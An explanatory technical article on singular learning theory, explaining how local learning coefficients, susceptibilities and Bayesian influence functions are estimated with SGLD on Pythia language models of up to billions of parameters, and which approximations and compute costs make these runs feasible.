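# Learning coefficients, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions on billion-parameter open language models

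## What do the three measurements measure, and on which models are they taken?

Singular learning theory, developed chiefly by Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of mathematical statistics about models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings describe the same probability distribution. Researchers have recently drawn three measurements of trained networks from the theory. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a network's solution is. Susceptibilities measure how each part of the network responds to a small change in the data. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) estimates how much one training example affects the network's performance on another piece of text. All three are computed by starting from the trained weights, disturbing them with many small noisy steps, and recording how the losses change.

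Much of the early work on language models used networks of a few million parameters. Three later studies used Pythia, a family of open language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated LLCs on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran the BIF on a model of 2.8 billion, and *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities on models of up to 1.4 billion. The people testing these methods at scale are largely the people who devised them. Researchers at Timaeus, a research organisation, wrote the susceptibility study alone, the LLC study with a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, which also funded it, and the BIF study with academics in Munich, Boulder and Melbourne.

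### Loss landscapes and degeneracy

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The average loss over a large body of text is a single number, L(w), which depends on the weights w, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

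The loss landscape is the graph of that function. If a network had only two weights, they would be the coordinates on a map and the loss would be the height of the ground. A real network has d weights, and training moves them downhill to a point where the loss is low.

The low points of the loss are usually not isolated. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a, then by b, and should return the input unchanged. The loss (ab − 1)² is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, including at a = 1, b = 1 and at a = 2, b = 0.5, and all those weight settings compute the same function. This is called degeneracy, and large networks have it in far more complicated forms. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) says roughly that a model is more singular, and so more degenerate, the more ways its parameters can vary without changing the function. Formally, a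 model is regular if every parameter setting gives a different distribution and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily data can distinguish neighbouring settings, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular.

Degeneracy causes problems for methods that use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. For the toy network at a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian equal 2, so its determinant is 2·2 − 2·2 = 0. On the map, raising a slightly and lowering b by the same amount moves you along the valley floor, where there is no curvature. The Hessian sends that direction to zero, so it has no inverse. A good deal of older theory needs the inverse or the determinant. For example, one classical measure of how flat a minimum is uses the logarithm of the determinant, which, as Lau and colleagues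 point out, is ill-defined for neural networks.

### The volume law

Singular learning theory replaces curvature with volume. Fix a minimum w* and a tolerance ε, and ask how much of the nearby weight space has a loss within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the useful quantity is how fast. A theorem that Watanabe brought into statistics from algebraic geometry gives the answer:

Vol(excess loss at most ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1), as ε → 0

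The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a rational number. The integer m, the multiplicity, adds a slowly varying logarithmic correction, and c is a constant. We call λ the global learning coefficient when the volume covers the whole parameter space, and the local learning coefficient of a minimum w* when the volume covers only a small ball around w*.

In a regular model, the loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid. Each of its d half-widths is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent d/2, which is half the parameter count regardless of the data.

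For comparison, Lau and colleagues use a degenerate case, the loss w₁²w₂⁴, with both weights between −1 and 1. The loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is shaped like a cross. For a given w₂, the loss is at most ε when |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂². When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), that bound exceeds 1, so every allowed w₁ qualifies. One quarter of the cross therefore has area ε^(1/4), plus the integral of √ε / w₂² from ε^(1/4) to 1, which is ε^(1/4) − √ε. The whole cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. For small ε the first term dominates, so the area scales as ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.

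The same sort of sum works for other two-weight losses on the same square, whose total area is 4:

| Loss | Area within ε of the minimum | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (regular) | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 |

At that tolerance, the region of low loss is over 2,000 times as large for the most degenerate loss as for the bowl. The second row shows a mild degeneracy that one could fix by deleting the idle weight and recounting the parameters. That fix doesn't work for the last row, where both weights matter but every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the Hessian there gives no information about the loss's shape.

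λ is called a measure of complexity because a solution with a larger λ needs its weights specified more precisely. Halving an already small tolerance takes about λ extra bits, which is one bit for the two-weight bowl and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴. λ also stays the same under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, unlike some Hessian-based flatness measures.

The learning coefficient measures complexity relative to a particular model, which can go against intuition. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-weight model that blends a very simple function, the identity, with a very complicated one, a random lookup table, in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. In this model the identity has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the simple function is the more complex one for the model to implement. They expect real networks to be less counterintuitive, but describe this as a hunch.

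### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can compute such a volume for a billion weights. What one can do is wander around near a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one point in training) and see how quickly the loss rises. The wandering has to follow a definite probability distribution, the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss on a sample of n examples, and w* is now the checkpoint. The first term makes weights with a high loss improbable, and a larger inverse temperature nβ strengthens this effect. The second term penalizes distance from the checkpoint, and γ, the localization strength, sets the size of the penalty. Without this term, the sampled weights could drift into another region, and the result would describe the wrong solution.

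To draw from this distribution, all the studies use some version of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). One step of the basic form is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/2) [ (nβ/B) Σ ∇ℓₖ(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*) ] + noise

The sum runs over a random batch of B examples, and ∇ℓₖ is the gradient of the loss on example k. This gradient term is an ordinary training step, which moves the weights towards lower loss. The term with γ moves them back towards the checkpoint. The noise is a fresh Gaussian random number for every weight, with variance η, which also sets the step size. Because the noise is matched to the step size, the visited points approximate the localized posterior instead of settling at a minimum. The approximation is imperfect because the steps are finite and each batch gives only a rough gradient. Each sample takes about as much compute as one training step.

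An SGLD run is called a chain, and each recorded set of weights is a draw. Researchers discard the early draws, called the burn-in, because the chain has not settled yet. For example, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced susceptibilities, used γ = 300, nβ = 30, η = 0.001 and four chains of 200 draws on a model with 3 million parameters. With that γ, each weight would typically move about 0.06 from its starting value if the loss had no effect. Runs on the larger Pythia models also adapt the step size for each weight (preconditioning) and sometimes let only some of the weights move (weight restriction).

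The LLC estimator needs only the losses along the chain:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) )

E[·] is the average over the localized posterior, estimated in practice by averaging over the draws. A short calculation shows why the formula recovers a volume exponent. If the volume within excess loss k of the minimum is ck^λ, the volume density at k is proportional to k^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by exp(−nβk). The product is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. This calculation ignores the logarithmic factor and the effect of γ. Lau and colleagues derive the formula more carefully from the Bayesian free energy, which contains the term λ log n, and recommend a temperature of β = 1/log n.

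A made-up example shows the arithmetic, and the same numbers will do for the other two measurements. Suppose that a checkpoint has a loss of 3.0, that nβ = 30, and that five draws give the following losses:

| Draw | Loss on the general sample | Loss on training example i | Loss on query j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
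| 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The average loss on the general sample is 3.5, so λ̂ = 30 × (3.5 − 3.0) = 15. A second checkpoint with the same loss of 3.0 but an average loss of 3.8 along the chain would have λ̂ = 24. The two predict text equally well, but the second is the more complex solution because disturbing its weights raises the loss more.

Lau and colleagues tested the LLC estimator on deep linear networks, which stack several layers of matrix multiplication with no nonlinear functions between them. These are the most realistic models for which the true learning coefficient is known. The estimates matched the theoretical values on networks of up to 100 million parameters, including when the weights came from ordinary training rather than an exact minimum. It is still a conjecture that the estimator with a γ term converges to the true LLC, and the conditions on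 γ are unknown.

Nobody knows the true LLC values for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Lau and colleagues had the same problem with an image network, ResNet18, so they compared estimates between networks that differ in only one respect, such as the learning rate. We can learn little from a single LLC of 15, but we may learn a good deal from a rise from 15 to 24 between two checkpoints of one training run, under the same sampling settings.

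### One identity, two more measurements

The LLC summarises the whole network in one number. Susceptibilities and the BIF concern particular data, and both are based on how a posterior average changes when some of the data are given slightly more weight.

Give each training example i a weight aᵢ, normally 1, so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−Σ aᵢℓᵢ(w)) times a prior. Let f(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights. Its average is a fraction, with the integral of f(w) exp(−Σ aᵢℓᵢ(w)) on top and the same integral without f, the normalising constant, underneath (leaving the prior unwritten). Differentiate with respect to aᵢ. In the top integral this brings down a factor −ℓᵢ(w) and gives −E[fℓᵢ]. The change in the normalising constant contributes +E[f]E[ℓᵢ]. Together:

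∂E[f] / ∂aᵢ = −( E[fℓᵢ] − E[f]E[ℓᵢ] ) = −Cov(f, ℓᵢ)

Estimating how f would change if example i had more weight does not require retraining. It is enough to check whether f and the loss on example i rise and fall together under the existing posterior. If they do, extra weight on the example lowers f. Changing the inverse temperature only multiplies the result by a constant. The classical influence function answers a similar question using the inverse Hessian, which does not exist when the loss landscape is degenerate.

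For the BIF, f is usually the loss on a query, meaning a piece of text whose prediction one wants to explain:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

with the covariance taken over the localized posterior. A negative value means that more weight on training example i would make the model better at query j. In the invented table, the deviations from the mean are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 for the training example and −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.3 for the query. The products add up to 0.13, the covariance is 0.13/5 = 0.026, and the BIF is −0.026. Since the loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens, the same formula works between single tokens. Kreer and colleagues also use a normalised version, a correlation between −1 and 1, because otherwise a few examples with wildly fluctuating losses can dominate the ranking.

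A susceptibility starts from a change in the data distribution as a whole. Let q be the original distribution and q′ another one, say computer code or legal text, and mix a small fraction h of q′ into q. The population loss becomes (1 − h)L + hL′, where L′ is the loss on q′. The fraction h now plays the part of the data weight, and the same differentiation gives

χ = (1/nβ) ∂E[φ] / ∂h = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

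The quantity φ is defined for one component C of the network, most often an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one). Baker and colleagues define φ as the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) when only the weights of C can vary and all the others stay fixed at their checkpoint values. The average of φ, multiplied by nβ, is an LLC estimate restricted to the component. A susceptibility is therefore something like the rate at which the component's learning coefficient changes as the data shift.

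The perturbation can be as small as a single token y in a context x, in which case L′ is just the loss on that token, ℓ_xy:

χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L)

Computing this for every head gives a list of numbers for the token, called its susceptibility vector. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens before interpreting the signs. A negative value, which they call expression, means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. A positive value, which they call suppression, suggests that the head lowers the token's probability, perhaps by promoting a different continuation. The size of a susceptibility is harder to interpret than its sign because the scale of h is arbitrary, and they warn against comparing magnitudes across different shifts in the data.

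The invented draws also give a susceptibility if the "component" is the entire network. Then φ is the general loss minus 3.0, with deviations −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1. If query j is a single token, the deviations of its loss minus the general loss are −0.2, 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2. The products sum to 0.03, so the covariance is 0.006 and the susceptibility is −0.006. The same five draws from one chain therefore give an LLC of 15, a BIF of −0.026 and a susceptibility of −0.006.

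In practice, only the LLC and the BIF can share all their chains. The BIF just requires running the model on all the training examples and queries at each draw, and Kreer and colleagues get every pair's influence from one set of draws. Head-by-head susceptibilities need a chain in which all the weights move, plus a separate set of chains for each head in which only that head's weights move. Baker and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to scaling their method.

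### The Pythia models

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released the models for research on how language models change during training and with size. Performance was a lesser concern, although the models came out about level with comparable open models of the time. There are eight sizes:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Parameters outside the embeddings |
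|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 19 million |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 85 million |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 302 million |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1.2 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 2.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 6.4 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 11.3 billion |

The embeddings are the tables that convert between tokens and the network's internal vectors, and they hold most of the parameters in the smallest model. The total heads column matters for susceptibilities because each head needs its own chains. Gordon and colleagues also use two smaller models from the family that are not in the 2023 paper, with 14 million and 31 million parameters.

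Biderman and colleagues trained all the models on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text that includes web pages, scientific papers, court opinions, emails and code. They trained each size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, which makes 16 models. Each training run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion in total.

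For each model they published 154 checkpoints: one of the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The dense early checkpoints are useful because a network can change a great deal in its first few hundred steps, which evenly spaced checkpoints would miss. The checkpoints are nearly indispensable for the LLC because, if its absolute value means little, one needs to compare it across a sequence of networks with the same architecture and data.

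Within each of the two versions of the data, models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in data order cannot explain why a small model and a large one develop differently. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 steps, the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose key terms were frequent in the training data. This correlation was largely absent from the smaller models and from earlier checkpoints.

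Public data matter just as much for the other two measurements. A susceptibility is a response to a shift away from the training distribution, so measuring it requires sampling from that distribution. The BIF assigns influence to training examples, which outsiders do not know for most commercial language models. With Pythia, outsiders can also rebuild the exact batch that the model saw at any step. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone who studies the effect of training data to use their tool for this, because the Pile contains 334 billion tokens and training stopped at 300 billion. A random passage from the Pile therefore has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being text that the standard models never saw.

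## Which approximations made runs at this size feasible?

Running the sampling procedure exactly is infeasible for a large model. Every step of a chain needs a new gradient of the loss, and computing one exactly over Pythia's training data would take a forward and a backward pass through 300 billion tokens, which is as much computation as training the model. Researchers therefore combined several approximations to reduce the computation, some of which also change what the final number means.

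The table lists the settings of the main runs. In the first row, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025, *Embryology of a Language Model*) used susceptibilities to follow a two-layer model of 3 million parameters through training. Urdshals and colleagues ran the LLC estimates, Gordon and colleagues the susceptibilities on Pythia, and Kreer and colleagues the three BIF runs. MLP layers sit between attention layers and process each token separately. A dash means the study lists no burn-in.

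| Run | Batch | Chains | Draws per chain | Burn-in | Step size | nβ | γ | Weights sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities, 3M model | 16 | 4 | 100 | – | 0.001 | 30 | 300 | each head in turn, and all |
| LLC, Pythia 14M to 6.9B | 32 | 4 | 200 (100 from 1B up) | – | 0.001 down to 0.000003 | 30 | 300 | all |
| Susceptibilities, Pythia-14M | 16 | 4 | 100, 55 steps apart | – | 0.00001 | 3 | 300 | each head in turn, and all |
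| Susceptibilities, Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 4 | 100, 160 steps apart | – | 0.00001 | 10 | 300 | each head in turn, and all |
| BIF between tokens, Pythia-2.8B | 64 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0000008 | 2,000 | 7,000 | attention |
| BIF scaling run, several Pythia sizes | 32 | 4 | 500 | 0 | 0.000005 | 30 | 300 | attention and MLP |
| BIF retraining test, Pythia-14M | 128 | 4 | 300 | 150 | 0.000002 | 800 | 50,000 | attention |

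### What carried over from small models

The combination of γ = 300, nβ = 30 and four chains was first used on a model with 3 million parameters. Urdshals and colleagues used it unchanged on a model with 6.9 billion, over 2,000 times the size, and it was also used in the BIF scaling run. Gordon and colleagues kept γ and the four chains but cut nβ to 3, or to 10 for their two largest models. These values have no theoretical derivation, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous understanding of how to choose γ and β. This is a problem because both help define the localized posterior, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

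Urdshals and colleagues kept the small model's step size of 0.001 for Pythia-14M, but reduced it to 0.0001 at 160 and 410 million parameters, 0.00001 at 2.8 billion and 0.000003 at 6.9 billion. In basic SGLD, the expected squared length of the noise in one step is the step size times the number of weights, and this product lies between about 9,000 and 42,000 for all their models. The noise in one step is therefore about as long for the largest model as for the smallest, but it is spread over 500 times as many weights, so each weight moves much less. This is another reason to compare LLCs between checkpoints of one model rather than between models of different sizes.

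### Making each step cheaper

**Small-batch gradients** save the most computation. A batch in the LLC study holds 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens instead of 300 billion. The batch gradient is correct on average, but it varies from batch to batch, which adds to the noise SGLD injects deliberately. The sampled points therefore spread too far in directions where gradients differ between training examples. Smaller steps help because the variance from the batches shrinks with the square of the step size, while the variance of the deliberate noise shrinks only in proportion to the step size. The theorems that guarantee a correct result assume long chains, usually with steps that shrink over time, but these runs use short chains with fixed steps.

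**Preconditioned SGLD** tackles a different problem. With one step size for every weight, the steepest direction sets the limit: if the steps are any larger, the loss shoots up. Weights in flatter directions then barely move. The usual remedy borrows from RMSProp, a training algorithm that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient:

vₜ = α vₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) gₜ²

step size for this weight = η / (√vₜ + c)

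Here gₜ is the weight's current gradient, α is a number slightly below 1, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sampler scales the noise to match. For example, if one weight has typical gradients of 1 and another of 0.01, the second gets steps about 100 times larger and noise about 10 times larger. This requires storing one extra number per weight. Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioned versions gave better results over a wider range of settings, and all three Pythia studies use a preconditioned sampler.

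In principle, a fixed rescaling of this kind changes how quickly the chain explores the localized posterior but not the posterior itself. But v changes as the chain moves, so an exact method would need a correction term that practical code often omits. The rescaling also affects the result when the chain is too short to explore the posterior fully, because it determines which weights move furthest.

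Preconditioning also doesn't help with some kinds of flat direction. In the toy network with loss (ab − 1)², the valley floor at a = b = 1 runs diagonally. Both weights have the same typical gradient there, so preconditioning gives them the same step size and doesn't speed up movement along the valley.

**Bfloat16** is a number format that takes 16 bits instead of the usual 32 and keeps about eight significant binary digits. Kreer and colleagues used it for the scaling run, where it reduces the weights of the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 11.2 gigabytes to 5.6. Rounding the weights probably does little harm, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, while the noise in a basic SGLD step of this run is about 0.002. It would matter if the code also rounded the losses to bfloat16, because the BIF is computed from small changes in the loss, and between 2 and 4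 the format can only represent multiples of 1/64.

### Narrowing what the chains explore

**Sampling near one checkpoint** avoids a search through all the weight settings that fit the data, which nobody could carry out for a network this size. It also makes the method usable in the middle of training, since the checkpoint doesn't have to be a minimum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, rely on this to follow the BIF from checkpoint to checkpoint. They also give a formula that makes clear what local sampling can miss. Suppose that the full posterior is split between two regions, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. Then

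Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within the regions + π_U π_V (μᵢ,U − μᵢ,V)(μⱼ,U − μⱼ,V)

where μᵢ,U is the average loss on example i in region U, and so on. Say that the regions are equally likely, that example i has an average loss of 2.0 in one and 3.0 in the other, and that query j has 4.0 and 4.6. The second term is then 0.25 × 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.15, nearly six times the covariance of 0.026 in the invented example with five draws. A chain that stays in U never sees this term. That may not matter if the question is about this particular trained model, but it could matter if one wants to predict what happens when someone retrains the model from scratch and it ends up in V.

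**Tempering** means choosing nβ freely instead of setting it to the number of training examples. Pythia's training used about 146 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. If each counted in full, the posterior would be extremely narrow and the sampling chain would have to take very small steps. Kreer and colleagues describe nβ as an effective number of samples, so setting nβ = 30 is like having only 30 samples. They argue that the amount of data that matters for gradient-based training need not equal the n of Bayesian statistics, so they tune nβ as a single number.

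We can see the effect most easily where the loss is quadratic around the checkpoint. Take a direction in which the average loss has curvature h. The localized posterior has variance 1/(nβh + γ) in that direction, and putting this into the LLC formula gives a contribution of

½ · h / (h + γ/nβ)

A regular model should get ½ from every direction. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the ratio γ/nβ is 10. A direction with curvature 1,000 then contributes almost the full ½, one with curvature 10 contributes ¼, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.005. The ratio acts as a soft threshold, and the estimate largely ignores directions flatter than that. It does the same for the BIF: Kreer and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, their measure equals a classical influence function with γ added to the Hessian's diagonal. (Users of classical influence functions add such a term anyway, to make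 the Hessian invertible.)

The threshold ranges from 3.5 to 100 across studies. It is 10 in the first small-model work, the LLC study and the BIF scaling run; 3.5 in the token-level BIF run; 30 or 100 in the susceptibility runs on Pythia; and 62.5 in the retraining test. Results from different rows of the table therefore reflect the loss landscape at different resolutions.

Kreer and colleagues suspect that the resolution can reverse the sign of an influence. In an image classifier, the BIF rated pictures of oranges as helpful for recognising a lemon, while EK-FAC, a standard approximation to classical influence functions, rated them as harmful. They guess that both are right, because oranges help the network recognise fruit in general at a coarse resolution but interfere with recognising lemons at a finer one. For the LLC, the factor nβ in front of the formula should cancel the effect of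 temperature, but Urdshals and colleagues report that in practice it doesn't. The theoretical β of 1/log n was too small to give them stable estimates.

The BIF study used the strictest **weight restriction**. Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights in most of their language experiments, and added the MLP weights for the scaling run and one other comparison. MLP layers hold about twice as many weights as attention layers in Pythia, so sampling only the attention weights of the 2.8-billion-parameter model leaves about 840 million.

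Freezing some of the weights saves memory, because the sampler doesn't have to store their gradients, noise or running averages. It also leaves the chain fewer dimensions to explore. The reduction in computation is smaller, because the whole network still has to run forward and gradients must still pass back through the MLP layers to reach the attention layers below them.

The restricted BIF measures only how one example would affect another if attention alone could learn. If the network stores a fact mainly in its MLP weights, the restricted BIF misses how a training example would strengthen the fact there, although it may still capture some effect through attention. For head-by-head susceptibilities, the restriction is part of the definition and saves no computation.

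Urdshals and colleagues list no restriction in the LLC study, but they first folded the scaling weights of the normalisation layers into the layers that follow. This removes some redundant parameters without changing what the model computes.

### Short chains and little data

**A few short chains** replace a full exploration of the posterior. The LLC estimates on the largest models use 400 draws in total. If the draws were independent, a correlation computed from 400 of them would have a standard error of about 0.05, and one computed from the 2,000 draws of the BIF scaling run would have a standard error of about 0.02. The real errors are larger because draws one gradient step apart resemble each other. Gordon and colleagues take between 55 and 200 steps between recorded draws, so their 400 draws carry more information than 400 consecutive ones would.

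A short chain can also limit how far the weights move, as γ does. At γ = 300, a typical weight is limited to moves of about 0.06. In basic SGLD, noise alone moves a weight by roughly √(step size × number of steps). For Pythia-14M in the LLC study, this is √(0.001 × 200) ≈ 0.45, so the chain reaches the limit set by γ. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it is √(0.000003 × 100) ≈ 0.017, so the chain would stop well short of that limit. Preconditioning rescales these distances, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the number of steps partly determines what the LLC estimate measures on the largest models, apart from any effect on convergence.

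Skipping the burn-in causes a related distortion. The BIF algorithm records the losses before it takes its first step, so without burn-in the first draw is the checkpoint itself. As the weights move away from it, the losses on most texts rise together, which adds some correlation between unrelated texts. In an LLC estimate, the low early losses pull the average down. The token-level BIF run discards the first 100 draws of each chain. The scaling run keeps them all, which matters less because its main purpose was to compare the BIF's running time with EK-FAC's.

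**Cutting sequences to 150 tokens**, as Kreer and colleagues did in the scaling run, makes each one nearly 14 times shorter than Pythia's full context of 2,048 tokens. It also rules out any influence that depends on longer passages, such as a name given a page earlier. The average loss changes too, because the model predicts less well when it has little preceding text, and those early tokens make up more of a short sequence. Urdshals and colleagues used the full context for the LLC.

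Measuring only a small subset of the data keeps the BIF computationally feasible. The scaling run covers 400 sequences from the Pile and 18 queries, each with a prompt and a completion. The 400 sequences have 150 tokens each, or 60,000 in total, which is one in five million of the tokens used in training.

Recording losses on only 400 examples doesn't distort the influence of any one of them, provided that the gradient batches come from the wider data, because the covariance between two losses doesn't depend on which other losses are recorded. But the "most influential example" is only the most influential of those 400. Finding the true source of a behaviour would mean searching the whole training set. Kreer and colleagues mention TrackStar, which searches at that scale by storing a compressed gradient for every training example, which can take up to 87 terabytes. Gordon and colleagues measure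 more text, with 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile.

**Keeping the measurement separate from the gradient step** reduces computation without changing the quantity being measured. Only the random batch used to update the weights needs a gradient. The measured texts need only forward passes, which can be batched, and one pass through a sequence gives the loss on every token in it. Computing the influence of each token on every other token therefore takes no more model runs than computing the influence of whole sequences. Classical methods need a gradient for each item, which makes token-by-token influence impractical for them.

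### The cost of one run

The BIF scaling run is a good case to work through because Kreer and colleagues give nearly all its settings. Four chains of 500 draws make 2,000 draws, and each draw requires a forward pass over 418 sequences of 150 tokens:

2,000 × 418 × 150 ≈ 125 million tokens of measurement

The 2,000 gradient steps use batches of 32, and assuming the same sequence length,

2,000 × 32 × 150 = 9.6 million tokens of sampling

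A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the sampling is equivalent to about 29 million forward tokens. Measuring accounts for roughly 80% of the run's compute. Likewise, training the model on 300 billion tokens is equivalent to 900 billion forward tokens, nearly 6,000 times the whole run. This ratio holds for any model size, because the compute for both training and the run grows with the number of parameters. With full-length sequences, the run would take about 14 times as much compute.

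Measuring the losses takes most of the compute, so the obvious way to reduce the total is to measure less often. Recording the losses at every tenth step would cut the total to just over a quarter, and might lose little information if neighbouring draws are nearly identical. Adding more gradient steps between draws takes comparatively little compute, at least for a BIF run.

The runs need little storage because the program records the losses at each draw and discards the weights. Saving the weights of the 2.8-billion-parameter model for 2,000 draws would take 11 terabytes in bfloat16. One loss per token per draw comes to 125 million numbers, or about 500 megabytes at four bytes each. If one loss per sequence is enough, the total is about 3 megabytes. The drawback is that without the weights, a new query requires new chains, or at least a rerun of the old ones.

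The finished table of influences between 60,000 training tokens and up to 2,700 query tokens takes up about another 650 megabytes. Kreer and colleagues also describe a version that updates the covariances as it goes, without storing loss records. This saves memory when there are more draws than items to compare, as there are with 418 sequences. With 62,700 separate tokens, it would need nearly 4 billion running totals, or about 16 gigabytes, so storing the loss records is the better choice.

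The LLC needs much less measurement because it uses only an average loss. For the larger models, Urdshals and colleagues took 400 gradient steps, each on 32 full-length sequences, for about 26 million tokens in total. They used eight more batches to measure the loss at the checkpoint itself. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on one H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory.

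Susceptibilities take the most compute, and sampling accounts for a much larger share of it. For Pythia-1.4B, four chains of 100 draws with 160 steps between draws come to 64,000 gradient steps. With four chains for each of the 384 heads and four more for the whole network, the total would be about 25 million gradient steps on 394 million sequences, compared with 146 million sequences in the original training run. Gordon and colleagues did not log their exact GPU hours, but they ran this model on ten machines with four H200s each, and their longest runs took up to five days.

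## Do learning coefficient estimates carry information on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters?

Nobody can check an LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B against the true value, because nobody has derived the true value for any transformer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each kind of model needs its own mathematical analysis. For networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians have exact values in some cases and only upper bounds in others.

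Estimates can miss the true value even where theory gives it. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) found that estimates for polynomial regression, a regular model, fell below the theoretical values. Its suggested explanation is that restricting the range of inputs makes such a model more singular than expected. The sampler could also be responsible, because the estimator largely ignores directions flatter than γ/nβ.

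Urdshals and colleagues therefore looked for a second measurement that should agree with the LLC. They chose compressibility, meaning how coarsely a model's weights can be stored before its loss rises by a set amount. A network that has found a general rule may need only a small part of its capacity, and should withstand more compression than one that has memorized its training data. Rounding the weights involves no Langevin sampling, so if the LLC estimates were mostly sampling noise, we would not expect them to agree with the rounding results.

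### From code lengths to bits per weight

The theory behind the comparison is the minimum description length principle, which ranks models by how briefly they let someone transmit the data. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a probability distribution and then the data, encoded so that likely sequences get short codes. The redundancy Rₙ is the extra length compared with a code built on the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n independent examples, there is a two-part code with

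Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity from the volume law, and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows.

In the proof, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution the model can express is within ε of one on the list. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra code length per example from using the wrong distribution. Each distribution on the list gets a name whose length is the negative logarithm of V(ε), the share of weight space whose settings come within ε of that distribution. A larger share therefore gives a shorter name.

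The sender transmits the name of the listed distribution closest to the best fit, then the data. A finer list requires longer names, but a coarser one adds about ε to the code length of each of the n examples. The best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n, which keeps the total added length bounded as n grows. The name then has length −log V(1/n), which is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n by the volume law.

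For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20. To leading order, specifying a solution therefore takes about 20 bits for the two-weight bowl (λ = 1) and 5 bits for the loss w₁²w₂⁴ (λ = 1/4).

The same accounting gives a reason to expect complexity to rise during training. The leading terms of the total code length are nL + λ log n. Suppose one solution has a loss of 2.1 and λ = 100, and another has a loss of 2.0 and λ = 500. The second solution's λ log n term is larger by 400 log n, but it saves 0.1 on every example, so its total code is shorter once n exceeds about 43,000. Theory explains such switches to a more complex solution well for Bayesian learning, but for ordinary gradient training researchers have only observed them in experiments.

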